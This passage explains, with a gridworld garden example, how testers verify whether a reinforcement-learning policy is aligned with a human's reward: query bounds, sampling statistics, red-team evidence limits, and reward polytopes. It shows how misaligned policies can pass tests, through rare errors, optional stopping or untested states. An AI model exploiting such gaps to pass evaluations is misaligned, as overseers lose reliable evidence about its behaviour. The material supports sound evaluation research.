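A lost run counts against the robot only if a better policy could have avoided the loss. Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest starts in their tasks were solvable. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, build this check into the choice of tests. They run a set of trained policies from each candidate start and discard the start if none of them passes. They measure the difficulty of each remaining start by the share of policies that fail. They also sort the starts by how differently the policies behave and how confident the policies are, and keep the most difficult start of each kind.

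The experiments used simplified versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed if its run ended within ten steps. In Space Invaders, MDPFuzz had found many starting states from which a single policy failed, but at least one other policy survived from only 38 percent of them. It may have been impossible for any policy to survive from the rest, in which case failing there shows no fault in the tested policy. In Seaquest, when tests were chosen using 15 policies, 20 other policies failed 61 percent of them on average, compared with 50 percent when tests were chosen because one policy failed them. How often policies fail from the same states depends on the game. In a separate experiment, about 88 percent of the other policies also failed from states where a single policy had failed in Space Invaders, but only about 25 percent did in Breakout.

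Passing such a check still doesn't quite prove that a failed policy acted suboptimally. Betten and colleagues fix all the chance events in a test case in advance, so a start counts as solvable if some policy survives that particular sequence of events. That policy may have survived by luck after taking an action that is worse on average, while the optimal action happened to lead to a loss. Breakout has no chance events, so the problem doesn't arise there.

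The link between failure and misalignment is weaker still in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026), which deals with teams of agents that share a reward. Each agent has learned its own Q-values. Before a run, the tester looks up the highest Q-value each agent assigns to the starting state. If one agent estimates a total reward of 100 and another estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong, and they may fail to work together. The method therefore runs the team only from starting states where the difference exceeds a threshold. In most of the configurations tested, it found more failures than random or genetic search alone.

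They call this difference a "Q-value gap". It compares two agents' estimates, so it differs from the action gap, which compares two actions. The tester has to read the agents' internal estimates, which isn't possible with a black-box policy. A run counts as a failure if its reward is far below the team's average, for example by two standard deviations, so even an optimal team could have a failure through bad luck.

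A tester who knows the action gaps can find a wrong answer, in the strict sense, in a failed run by looking up the gap of each recorded action. If there are no chance events and an optimal policy would have earned more from the same start, at least one gap must be positive, because the lost reward is the discounted sum of the gaps along the run. This also works for runs that end well but lose too much reward on the way, such as robot A's trip from J2. In a task like Humanoid, where 47 numbers describe the start alone, calculating exact action gaps is hardly feasible, so testers look for crashes and falls instead.

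Where action gaps are available, they can also guide the search. A mistake loses more reward where the gap is larger, but a large gap doesn't mean the robot is likely to make one. Robot A gets J1 right, where the gap is 7, and J2 wrong, where it is 2. If a robot's reward function differs only slightly from the human's, any mistakes will probably be at junctions where the human's choice is close. A tester who wants to disprove exact alignment could therefore start with the smallest gaps, while one worried about serious damage would start with the largest.

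## What a pass establishes about a robot of which nothing is assumed

A wrong answer from any robot disproves exact alignment. Right answers are harder to interpret, because the tester wants to use them to draw conclusions about actions he has not seen. What he can conclude depends on what he knows about how the robot picks its actions. He may know that it follows a lookup table, he may be able to read the probabilities it uses, or he may only be able to watch what it does. In each case, he does not assume that the robot has a reward function or any other reason to act consistently from one state to the next.

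### Robots that follow a lookup table

If the robot follows a lookup table, one query at a state shows which action it will always take there. The tester can therefore verify exact alignment by querying every state that has a suboptimal action, such as J1, J2 and J3 in the garden.

We can show that no shorter test is enough by imagining an adversary who answers for the robot and fills in its table as she goes. She always gives an optimal action. If the tester stops without asking about J1, she can complete the table with "round", which makes the robot aligned, or with "through the bed", which makes it robot B. Both tables fit every answer so far, so the tester's verdict is wrong for one of them. Robot B therefore passes every test that omits J1. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers give no information about J1. The same argument applies to any state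 with a suboptimal action, in any environment, so if there are m such states, exact verification takes m queries.

Choosing the states at random helps only a little. If the tester queries k of the m states, a robot that is wrong in just one of them passes with probability 1 − k/m. The tester has to query 95 percent of the states to catch that robot 95 percent of the time. *Value Alignment Verification* says that querying every state takes a lot of resources in discrete problems and is impossible in many real ones, where states vary continuously.

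Software testing has the same limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states that black-box testing can show that a program conforms to its specification only on the execution paths that the tests exercise. The limit is this severe because nothing is assumed about the robot, so its policy could be any possible table, including ones that no sensible designer would produce. Any assumption that rules out some tables may reduce the number of queries needed, and assuming that the robot maximises some reward function can rule out a great many.

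### Robots that choose at random

Some robots compute a probability for each action and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. If the tester can read the probabilities, one reading per state is enough to verify exact alignment, because he only has to check that every action with a positive probability is optimal. At J1 he would read 0.95 and 0.05 for robot C and fail it at once. With readings from all states, he can also calculate the robot's loss starting from each state and so determine whether it is ε-aligned for any given ε.

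Many learned policies can't pass the exact version of this check. A neural network usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives every action a positive probability. If the robot draws its actions from those probabilities, it is misaligned for ε = 0 if any state has a suboptimal action. If it always takes the most probable action and breaks ties in a fixed way, it follows a lookup table with one action for each state.

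Usually the tester can only see which action the robot takes. *Value Alignment Verification* proves in Proposition 1 that no finite number of queries can then verify exact alignment, even if the environment has finitely many states and actions. The proof uses a robot that picks every action with equal probability. If it picks an optimal action in some state with probability q, it answers n queries there correctly with probability qⁿ, which is above zero for every n. If the state also has a suboptimal action, the robot is misaligned but may still pass.

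The printed proof assumes only that the human's reward differs between some states, which isn't quite enough. In a corridor where every action moves the robot one cell forward, the cells may have different rewards, but all actions are optimal and every robot is aligned. The proposition needs at least one state with a suboptimal action, and nearly every environment worth testing has one.

A robot that picks uniformly at random is in practice easy to catch. At J1, it passes ten queries about once in a thousand tests. Robots that seldom make a mistake are more of a problem. Robot C passes ten queries at J1 with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the tester needs 59 queries to bring this below 5 percent. A robot that cuts through the bed once in a thousand trips would usually pass those as well:

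| How often the robot cuts through at J1 | Passes 10 queries | Passes 60 queries | Passes 300 queries | Loss from J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every second trip | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.5 |
| one trip in 20 (robot C) | 60% | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.35 |
| one trip in 1,000 | 99% | 94% | 74% | 0.007 |

The table could continue indefinitely. For any number of queries, some misaligned robot errs so rarely that it answers almost exactly as an aligned robot would, and so passes almost as often. If a test passes aligned robots at least 95 percent of the time, it also passes some misaligned robots nearly 95 percent of the time. When ε = 0, the two error rates in the tester's optimisation problem, taken over all policies, therefore add up to at least 1, so by this measure the test is no better than tossing a coin without querying the robot.

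The robots that are hardest to catch here also lose the least, so a finite test becomes possible again if the human accepts a small loss. For ε = 1, a robot is misaligned in the garden if it cuts through at J1 on more than one trip in seven, or if it takes the wrong route at J2 or J3 on more than half of its trips. Twenty queries at J1 and five each at J2 and J3 are enough to catch any such robot at least 95 percent of the time. But the test has a high rate of false alarms, and robot C fails it 64 percent of the time. The tester must still visit every state where a mistake could matter.

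### Testing a random sample of states

A tester who cannot visit every such state can ask how often the robot makes a mistake, instead of whether it ever does. He draws n states at random from some distribution and queries each one once. Let p be the probability that such a query gets a wrong answer. It doesn't matter for p whether the robot is always wrong in a few states or occasionally wrong in many. If the draws are independent, all n answers are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

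$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the robot answers all n queries correctly, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 queries.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without injuring a bile duct can rule out a risk above 3 percent, but not a risk of 2 percent.

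The formula doesn't include the number of states, so three hundred queries give the same limit in the garden as in an environment with a billion states. This doesn't contradict the adversary argument, because robot B has a low error rate if trips rarely start at J1.

"95 percent confidence" means that a robot with an error rate above the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. Neither this figure nor the error bounds in the tester's optimisation problem give the share of passing robots whose error rates are below the limit.

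Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. She calculates that 299 clean trials are needed for a 1 percent rate. Showing that a rate has halved can take more. A clean result on 138 prompts only doubles the odds that the rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, and a tenfold increase in those odds takes 458 prompts.

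One wrong answer outweighs any number of right ones when the question is whether alignment is exact, but her comparison also shows that this doesn't hold for questions about rates. With 520 prompts and the same two rates, finding no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than finding one. A single harmful output even favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1 percent would produce about five on average.

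A tester can apply the same statistics to whole runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that buys a policy from a vendor and can only send it states and receive actions. The paper counts a run as failed if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, and it bounds the failure rate with the exact Clopper–Pearson formula, which also covers tests with some failures. If 45 runs produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent. For 300 action queries with one wrong answer, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the rate of wrong answers at 95 percent confidence, compared with 1 percent when there are no wrong answers.

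These limits assume that the tester chooses the number of queries beforehand. A tester who restarts the count after each wrong answer until he gets 300 right in a row will eventually pass any robot that is sometimes right. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, worked out a limit that holds even if developers watch the results come in and stop whenever they are satisfied. It applies to the probability that the next run shows a new kind of failure, the reasoning being that developers can repair or prepare for the kinds they have already seen. Their model assumes that the system stays the same throughout, so a repair that also changed the robot's other answers would require a new test.

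### From an error rate to lost reward

An error rate of 1 percent may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the errors cost. To turn it into lost reward, the tester has to draw his states from the right distribution, which is the one the robot itself produces. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) writes it as

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

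The discounted state distribution is the share of time the robot spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The tester can sample from it by letting the robot run from a usual starting state. At each state the robot reaches, he stops the run with probability 1 − γ, and if he stops, he uses that state for his query. With γ = 0.99, the robot reaches 100 states on average, including the one where he stops it.

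By the performance difference lemma, the robot's loss is the expected discounted sum of the action gaps along its own route. The weights in that sum add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is 1/(1 − γ) times the average gap under d. A right answer has a gap of zero, and a wrong one has at most the largest gap in the environment, G. If the robot errs with probability p in states drawn from d, then

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \frac{pG}{1-\gamma}.$$

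With γ = 0.99, G = 10 and p = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 10 / 0.01 = 10. In effect, the robot makes 100 choices that count, one of them is wrong on average, and a wrong choice loses at most 10. To lower the limit to 1, the tester needs an error rate of 0.1 percent, which requires about 3,000 right answers in a row. With γ = 0.999, the same limit would require about 30,000.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove the same result for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. They write u for the largest gap and ε for the error rate (not the tolerance), and show that the extra cost is at most uTε. They explain that u is small when an optimal policy could recover within a few steps of any mistake, but may grow as large as T when a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task.

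The tester could also measure total reward directly instead of querying actions. GS and colleagues do this too, using a bound called Hoeffding's inequality, but it can take far more data. If the reward at each step can vary by 10 and γ is 0.99, a run's total can vary by 1,000. Estimating the average total to within 10 at 95 percent confidence then takes about 15,000 runs under this bound. A tester who queries actions needs only 300 queries, each after a short run, because he has already calculated which actions lose no reward.

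His result is weaker than ε-alignment because it limits only the average loss from the usual starting states. Suppose one trip in a thousand starts at J1 and the rest start at J3 or J4. Robot B passes a test on 300 random trips with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 percent. Its average loss is only 0.007 per trip, well within the limit that the test supports, but it loses 7 whenever it starts at J1.

### Sampling from the human's states

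Running an untested robot to find out where it goes may be slow or dangerous. The tester could instead follow an optimal policy himself, record the states he reaches and ask the robot what it would do in them. He could prepare this test in advance and reuse it for every robot. In the garden, it would be as good as running the robot, since a trip has only one junction and the robot's choice there can't lead it to another, but in most tasks it gives a much weaker guarantee.

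Suppose a robot has to follow a road for 100 steps, and at each step on the road it steers into the ditch with probability 0.01. One correct action would bring it back, so a mistake loses only 1 if the robot then acts correctly. But this robot never takes that action, and it loses another 1 for every step it stays in the ditch. An optimal policy never leaves the road, so the tester asks only about states on the road and finds an error rate of 1 percent. If he put this rate into the formula for the robot's own states, he would expect a loss of at most 1, but the robot loses 37 on average. If he had sampled from the robot's own states, 37 percent of the answers would have been wrong, and he would have noticed the problem almost at once.

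Researchers first studied this problem in imitation learning, which trains a robot to copy an expert. The robot learns from the states the expert visits, but has to act in the states its own mistakes lead to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these mistakes compound, so the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. As Ross and colleagues state the result, a policy with error rate ε on the expert's states can lose up to T²ε more than the expert over T steps, if it can lose at most 1 per step. In the road example, this bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which rules nothing out, since a robot that spent all 100 steps in the ditch would lose no more than that. They also note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T.

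*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The robot makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. When ε is small, the first mistake has a probability of about ε at each of the T steps and loses about T/2 steps on average, so the expected loss is roughly εT²/2. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) finds the same pattern for discounted rewards, with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this factor is 10,000 instead of 100.

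Ross and colleagues' remedy for training was DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and records what the expert would have done in the states the learner reaches. A tester who runs the robot and looks up the optimal action in each state it reaches does much the same thing, but doesn't train the robot on those actions.

The two guarantees are closer when mistakes are hard to undo. If u is as large as T, the limit for the robot's own states is also T²ε, so running the robot does not improve the tester's worst-case guarantee.

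### Rare states with large gaps

Random sampling works badly when most of the possible loss comes from states that the robot rarely visits. Suppose one state makes up a ten-thousandth of the distribution d, and a wrong action there has a gap of 10,000. A robot that always takes that action has an average loss of 0.0001 × 10,000 / 0.01 = 100. But 300 random queries miss the state 97 percent of the time, and the robot then passes if it acts correctly everywhere else.

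The formula pG/(1 − γ) still holds here, but the limit it gives is useless. G is now 10,000, so 300 right answers show only that the average loss is below 10,000. The tester would need about three million right answers to bring the limit down to 1.

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about rare harms from AI models. Suppose a model's rate of harm is either 0.1 percent or half that. Finding no harm in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even finding none in 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is again half as large. She argues that for harms this rare, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

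Unlike the people who run such benchmarks, the tester knows the action gaps, so he can directly query the states where a wrong action loses the most. If the robot uses a lookup table, one query in each of these states is enough. If it may choose at random, the 3/n rule applies again within each state. After 300 right answers in the state with the gap of 10,000, the robot might still take the wrong action there 1 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 100 per choice. The tester would need about 30,000 right answers to bring the expected loss down to 1.

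More informative queries would help more than additional queries. Kaur compares a benchmark with a test that brings out harmful behaviour in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single clean result from that test gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones once in 2,000. For action queries, the equivalent would be a state in which most misaligned robots choose wrongly. But the tester can't identify such a state without assuming something about how misaligned robots behave. If every policy is possible, a robot may choose wrongly in any one state and correctly in all the others.

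## What a pass establishes about a robot that maximises some reward

Suppose the tester puts a robot at J2 and the robot goes round the flower bed, a route of eight path cells. If the robot prefers short trips and weighs path cells against bed cells in the same way everywhere, it will also go round at J1, where the way round is only three cells long. The tester can therefore infer the robot's action at J1 from its action at J2, which would be impossible if the robot followed an arbitrary lookup table.

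*Value Alignment Verification* reaches conclusions of this kind by assuming that the robot is *rational*, meaning that every action it takes with positive probability is optimal under a single reward function R′, which may differ from the human's. The paper's provable tests also assume that R′ is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's reward. In the garden, these features are the numbers of path cells and bed cells, so two weights (w_p, w_b) describe each reward function. The human's weights are (−1, −10), robot A's are (−1, −5) and robot D's are (−1, −8).

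### The consistent reward set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Brown and colleagues call it the policy's *consistent reward set*. To find it, one compares each action the policy takes with every alternative, assuming that the robot follows the policy afterwards. Let $\Phi_\pi^{(s,a)}$ be the list of expected discounted feature totals that a robot collects by taking action a once in state s and then following π. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up gives $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so π is optimal under the weights w exactly if

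$$w \cdot \left(\Phi_\pi^{(s,a)} - \Phi_\pi^{(s,b)}\right) \ge 0$$

for every state s, every action a that π takes there and every other action b. It is enough to change one action at a time because of a result called the policy improvement theorem: if no single change raises the total from any state, no combination of changes does.

When each state has a reward of its own, the same condition can be written with matrices:

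$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the list of state values under π. P_π averages these values over the possible next states under π, and P_a does the same for action a. The inequality requires the first average to be at least as large as the second.

In the garden, each junction with a suboptimal route gives one inequality for the human's optimal policy:

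| Junction | Best route (path, bed) | Other route (path, bed) | Difference | Under the human's weights | Under A's | Under D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −1) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| J2 | (8, 0) | (0, 1) | (8, −1) | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| J3 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The results under the human's weights are the action gaps. J4 adds no condition because both routes there have the same feature totals. Robot A's reward function is outside the consistent reward set because its result at J2 is negative.

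Robot D's reward function is in the set, although D may cut through the bed at J2. The set also contains the reward function with weights (0, 0), under which every policy is optimal, including one that tramples flowers at every opportunity. A tester who knows only that a robot's reward function is in the set therefore can't conclude that the robot is aligned.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also used an adjustable penalty that favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. These rules help someone who must choose one reward function, but the robot already has its own, and the rules may exclude it.

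The zero reward also makes rationality a weaker assumption than it seems. Robot B goes through the bed at J1, round at J2 and left at J3. If it is rational, its weights must satisfy

$$3w_p \le w_b, \qquad 8w_p \ge w_b, \qquad -2w_p \ge 0.$$

The inequalities for J1 and J2 together give 8w_p ≥ 3w_p, so w_p cannot be negative. The inequality for J3 means that w_p cannot be positive either, so w_p must be zero, and then w_b must be zero as well. Robot C sometimes takes each route at J1, which requires 3w_p = w_b, and the same steps leave only the zero reward. Every policy maximises the zero reward, so both robots are rational in the formal sense. Assuming that a robot is rational therefore helps the tester only if the tester also excludes the zero reward.

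### The aligned reward polytope

Brown and colleagues exclude it by making the inequalities strict. They compare each action a that is optimal for the human with each action b that is not, and let the human's optimal policy π\* take over afterwards:

$$w' \cdot \left(\Phi_{\pi^*}^{(s,a)} - \Phi_{\pi^*}^{(s,b)}\right) > 0$$

The weights w′ that satisfy all these inequalities form the *aligned reward polytope*. Lemma 1 of the paper states that every rational robot with weights in this region is exactly aligned. The proof has four steps:

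1. Suppose the robot's weights satisfy all the inequalities. If π\* takes over after one action, every action that is optimal for the human then earns more under the robot's reward function than every action that is not.
2. π\* itself takes only actions that are optimal for the human, so no suboptimal action can improve on it. By the policy improvement theorem, π\* is optimal under the robot's reward function too.
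3. The totals in the inequalities are therefore the highest the robot can achieve after each action. In every state, each action that is optimal for the human beats each one that is not, even when the robot plans the rest of the trip for itself.
4. A rational robot takes only actions with the highest achievable total under its own reward function. None of these can be suboptimal for the human, so the robot is exactly aligned.

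The garden's polytope has three inequalities, but the tester needs to check only two, because

$$(3, -1) = (8, -1) + 2.5 \times (-2, 0).$$

If the results for J2 and J3 are positive, the result for J1 must also be positive. The two remaining conditions are that a path cell carries a penalty and that the penalty for a bed cell is more than eight times as large. Robot A fails because its penalty for a bed cell is only five times its penalty for a path cell. Robot D fails because it is exactly on the boundary at J2, where the inequality is strict. The zero reward fails both conditions.

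Suppose the garden had another thousand junctions, each with a choice between one bed cell and a detour of n path cells, where n is at most 8. Each junction would add a row (n, −1), which equals (8, −1) plus (8 − n)/2 times (−2, 0). The same two conditions would therefore still be enough, whereas testing an arbitrary lookup table would take more than a thousand queries. Fewer queries are needed because there are few features. The polytope is specific to one environment, because the feature totals depend on its layout.

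Step 2 of the proof does not cover the case where several actions are optimal for the human. It rules out improvements through actions that are suboptimal for her, but the robot may also prefer one of her optimal actions to another. Suppose she is indifferent between sunny and shaded path cells, while the robot receives a reward of −1 for each sunny cell and −0.1 for each shaded one. From junction X, one route crosses three sunny cells to the gate. The other crosses two sunny cells to junction Y, where the robot can continue over two more sunny cells or two shaded ones.

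The human's reward is −3 for the direct route from X and −4 for the route through Y, whichever way the robot continues from Y. If π\* takes the sunny cells at Y, the only inequality compares three sunny cells with four, and the robot's weights satisfy it. But the robot goes through Y and then into the shade, because its own reward is −2.2 for that route and −3 for the direct one. The human's reward is then 1 lower than on the direct route.

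The lemma holds if tied actions always have the same feature totals, as at J4. It also holds if the tester includes the inequalities for every optimal policy π\*, not just one. The robot in the example would then fail, because three sunny cells reduce its reward more than two sunny and two shaded ones.

Lemma 1 is also only a sufficient condition, so a robot can be aligned without having a reward function in the polytope. Robot D, for example, is exactly aligned if it always breaks its tie at J2 by going round. Some reward functions outside the polytope even guarantee alignment. Suppose a junction offers three sunny cells, three shaded cells or four shaded cells. The robot that likes shade always takes the three shaded cells, which is one of the two best routes for the human. But it would rather cross four shaded cells than three sunny ones, so it violates an inequality. A tester who failed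 every robot outside the polytope would wrongly fail this one.

In experiments on random gridworlds, the tests based on the robot's weights or on its preferences between trajectories made no mistakes. But Brown and colleagues ran these tests only on misaligned robots, so they could not have observed a false negative. They also drew the human's weights at random. With random weights, two actions are almost never tied unless they have the same feature totals, so the gap in step 2 was also unlikely to show up.

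### Four kinds of question that can prove alignment

Brown and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, lists four kinds of query that allow efficient exact verification of a rational robot that shares the human's features. With k features, and at most d possible next states after any action, the numbers of queries are:

| What the tester asks about | Queries needed | In the garden |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 | 1 |
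| The robot's reward in single states | at most k | 2 |
| The robot's values V\* and Q\* | at most k(d + 1) | at most 4 |
| Which of two trajectories the robot prefers | grows with the logarithm of the precision required | 2 |

If the robot reports its weights, the tester multiplies them by the rows he has calculated in advance and checks that every result is positive. He can use the same rows for every robot. If he instead computed the robot's optimal policy and evaluated it under the human's reward function, he would have to repeat that computation for each robot.

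If a robot can only report its reward in particular states, the tester can work out its weights from those reports. In the garden, he asks for the reward of one path cell and one bed cell. Each answer gives a linear equation in the weights, and k independent equations determine k weights. If the answers contain random errors, he can ask more questions and estimate the weights by linear regression.

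Values take an additional step. The reward in a state is the difference between the value of an action there and the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

$$R'(s) = Q'^{*}(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V'^{*}(s')$$

For each state whose reward he needs, the tester asks for one Q-value and the values of up to d next states. In the garden, every move has only one possible outcome, so he asks two questions for each of two cells.

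When the tester asks the robot to compare trajectories, each strict preference shows which side of a plane the weights are on. He needs enough preferences to confine the weights to the polytope, but he never learns the weights themselves. In the garden, he can ask whether the robot prefers eight path cells to one bed cell, and two path cells to four. These questions reproduce the rows for J2 and J3 exactly. Two preferences were also enough in one of Brown and colleagues' gridworlds, an island with a goal, open ground and water. The robot had to prefer reaching the goal to crossing more open ground, and open ground to water.

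The logarithm in the table applies to preferences between randomly generated trajectories. Each preference rules out some of the remaining weights, so the region of possible weights shrinks exponentially on average. This closely approximates the polytope, which is slightly weaker than the exact verification in the theorem. A single trajectory also may not match a policy's average feature totals when outcomes depend on chance. The result is exact when the tester can choose trajectories that reproduce the rows, as in the garden.

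### Why actions are not on the list

All four kinds of query are about the robot's objective, and many robots cannot answer them. A tester with a black-box policy sees only its actions, which are less informative for two reasons.

An action shows only that the robot considers it *at least as good* as the alternatives. When robot D goes round at J2, the tester learns that 8w_p ≥ w_b, but Lemma 1 requires 8w_p > w_b. Asking D whether it prefers eight path cells to one bed cell would reveal its indifference, if the robot may answer "neither". When D has to act, it must pick a route, and it may happen to pick the right one.

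The other reason is that the robot's choice depends on what it plans to do later. The rows of the polytope are calculated as if the human's optimal policy takes over after the queried action, but the robot expects to follow its own policy. Suppose the robot is at a junction outside the garden. Going right leads to the gate over six path cells. Going left leads over one path cell to a second junction, where the robot can reach the gate over three more path cells or one bed cell. The human wants it to go left and then take the three path cells, for a total reward of -4 instead of -6.

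Suppose a robot earns 1 for each path cell and 10 for each bed cell. It goes left, as the human wants, because it can then reach the flower bed and earn 11 instead of 6. The tester might conclude that the robot prefers four path cells to six, but it actually prefers six. He would discover the problem only by querying the second junction as well.

In the garden, no trip passes through two junctions, so ties are the only complication. Suppose a rational robot goes round at J2 and left at J3, and the tester knows that its weights are not both zero. These answers show that the results for J2 and J3 are zero or more. The result for J1 equals the result for J2 plus 2.5 times the result for J3, so it can be zero only if both of those are zero, which would require both weights to be zero. The result for J1 is therefore positive, and the robot always goes round there, even though nobody has queried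 it at that junction.

If the robot also follows a lookup table, the tester has now verified exact alignment with two queries instead of three. The assumption rules out only four of the 16 tables, because the other 12 are each optimal under some non-zero pair of weights. Robot B, which would otherwise have passed, follows one of the excluded tables.

If the robot may break ties at random, the answers at J2 and J3 are less conclusive than the inference about J1. Robot D might go through the bed on half of its trips from J2 or on one in a thousand, and either would be rational. The tester then again has to count repeated answers, at least in states where the robot might be indifferent. Brown and colleagues use the polytope to choose states for action queries, but only as a heuristic.

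### Robots that are not rational

A robot's reward function is a reliable guide to its behaviour only if the robot is rational. The robot described earlier has the human's reward function, but its planner searches only routes of up to seven cells. When asked, it truthfully reports its weights as (−1, −10) and prefers a trajectory with eight path cells to one with a single bed cell. It passes both tests but still cuts through the bed at J2, where a single action query would catch the error. Action queries prove less than the other kinds about a rational robot, but they are much better at exposing one that fails to act on its own reward function.

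*Human irrationality* (2021) shows how ignoring this kind of short-sightedness can mislead an observer. In its gridworld example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom because she cannot see the one at the top. A robot that assumes she is nearly rational concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much worse than the top one. In experiments on random environments and a driving task, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

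Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy rules out no reward function if nothing is known about how the agent plans. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One example is a planner that always produces that policy, whatever the reward function is.

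Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot identify an agent's reward function by choosing the simplest explanation of its policy. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the reward function and the planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. One pairs a zero reward with a planner that contains the whole policy, and another pairs a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes with a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward. An agent that maximises a reward function also behaves identically to one that minimises its negative, and their descriptions are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent values or how it reasons, which observation alone cannot supply.

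Their paper is about inferring human preferences. A tester who queries a robot's actions needs to know less, because alignment depends only on the policy. He does not have to know whether the robot maximises (−1, −10) or minimises (1, 10). The inference from J2 and J3 to J1 works in both cases, as long as the robot acts *as if* it maximised some non-zero combination of the two features. But he has to assume that the robot's planner does not ignore rewards, because a planner that ignores them can produce robot B, and no set of answers that leaves out J1 can exclude robot B.

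A robot that is only close to rational can also behave like robot B. For example, it might get a reward of −1 for each path cell and −5.5 for each bed cell, and accept any route whose total reward is at most 2.5 below the best. At J1 it may go through the bed for −5.5, although going round would give −3. At J2 it may go round for −8, although going through would give −5.5. If it also goes left at J3, it matches robot B at every junction that matters.

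If each of the robot's choices may be up to δ worse than its best option, right answers at J2 and J3 show only that the results there are at least −δ, a slack of δ each. The slack for J1 is the slack from J2 plus 2.5 times the slack from J3, so the result for J1 may be as low as −3.5δ.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use similar inequalities in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They observe several imperfect agents, assume a known limit on how far each falls short of the optimum, and keep the reward functions compatible with all the agents' behaviour. They also have to fix the scale of rewards, because shrinking all the rewards enough would bring any behaviour within the limits. Even then, a reward function that gives the same reward everywhere remains compatible, just as the zero reward does for exactly rational robots. The method relies on the assumed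 limits being true, and a tester would have to get such a limit from somewhere other than the action queries.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces the set of consistent rewards with a graded measure. The closer an agent's behaviour is to optimal under a reward function, the more compatible that function is with the behaviour. This suits a nearly rational robot, but the robot with costs of 1 and 5.5 shows that a fairly good fit at the queried junctions does not guarantee the right action at another.

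A small error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. Under additional assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The garden is a mild case of this kind, with a factor of 3.5 at J1. Because of this risk, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a different method, which learns how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks where the rewards are already known.

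Much of this literature assumes that the agent makes random mistakes and that worse mistakes are rarer. Under that assumption, how often the agent takes each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another. A robot that goes round 99 times in 100 has a stronger preference than one that does so 60 times. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this randomness to identify the reward function, so its results do not cover deterministic agents. A tester cannot use the randomness to verify exact alignment, because an agent with this randomness, like any softmax policy, sometimes takes suboptimal actions.

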